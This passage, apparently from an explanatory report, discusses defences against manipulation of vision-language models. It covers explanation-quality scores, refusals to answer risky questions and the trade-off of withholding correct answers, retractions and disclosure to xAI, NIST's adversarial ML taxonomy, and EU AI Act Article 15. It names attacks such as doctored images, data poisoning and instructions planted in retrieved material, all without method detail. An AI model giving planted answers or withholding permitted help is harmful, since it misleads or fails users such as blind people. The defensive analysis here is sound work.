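In an experiment by He and colleagues, scores rating a model's explanation of its answer helped people reject wrong answers, and describing the scores in words helped even more. The researchers tested the scores on ordinary mistakes, not planted ones. One of the two measures uses another VLM to check details of the explanation against the picture, so if a doctored picture misleads both models, the second may confirm the first one's mistake. The scores can also fail without an attack. Among GPT-4o's answers to questions from blind people, wrong ones scored slightly higher on average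 than right ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Declining to answer is safer when a mistake could cause serious harm. A model that doesn't answer questions about whether a wild mushroom is edible can't give a planted answer that it is safe. Some models were similarly protected against identity swaps because they refused to identify people, though this didn't protect them against a doctored news screenshot. But refusals also withhold correct answers from everyone, including blind people who may have nobody else to ask at that moment.

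When a company discovers a false answer, it can publish a retraction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms spread such corrections, label AI answers that may result from manipulation, and limit how widely those answers circulate. A correction posted in a reply on X could reach later readers, but people who have already left the thread might never see it. A company that runs a private chatbot could notify users directly if it kept enough records to identify them.

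A retraction depends on somebody reporting the error and the company acting on the report. Zhang and colleagues told xAI about their attacks on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They received no response.

### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI and possible defences, which it revised in March 2025. It covers poisoned data and models, inputs altered to cause mistakes, and instructions planted in material that a model retrieves. For datasets assembled from web addresses, NIST recommends that publishers provide hashes and that developers check their downloads against them. NIST warns that existing defences have limits. The document gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary, but following it is voluntary.

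Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The law doesn't prescribe a particular filter or set a maximum attack success rate.

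Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 could cover a VLM that helps to diagnose patients, but it wouldn't normally cover a general chatbot that explains a dashboard light. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity. Those duties concern much larger-scale risks than one driver's wrong answer, so a provider might not test for a narrow poisoning attack on an everyday subject.
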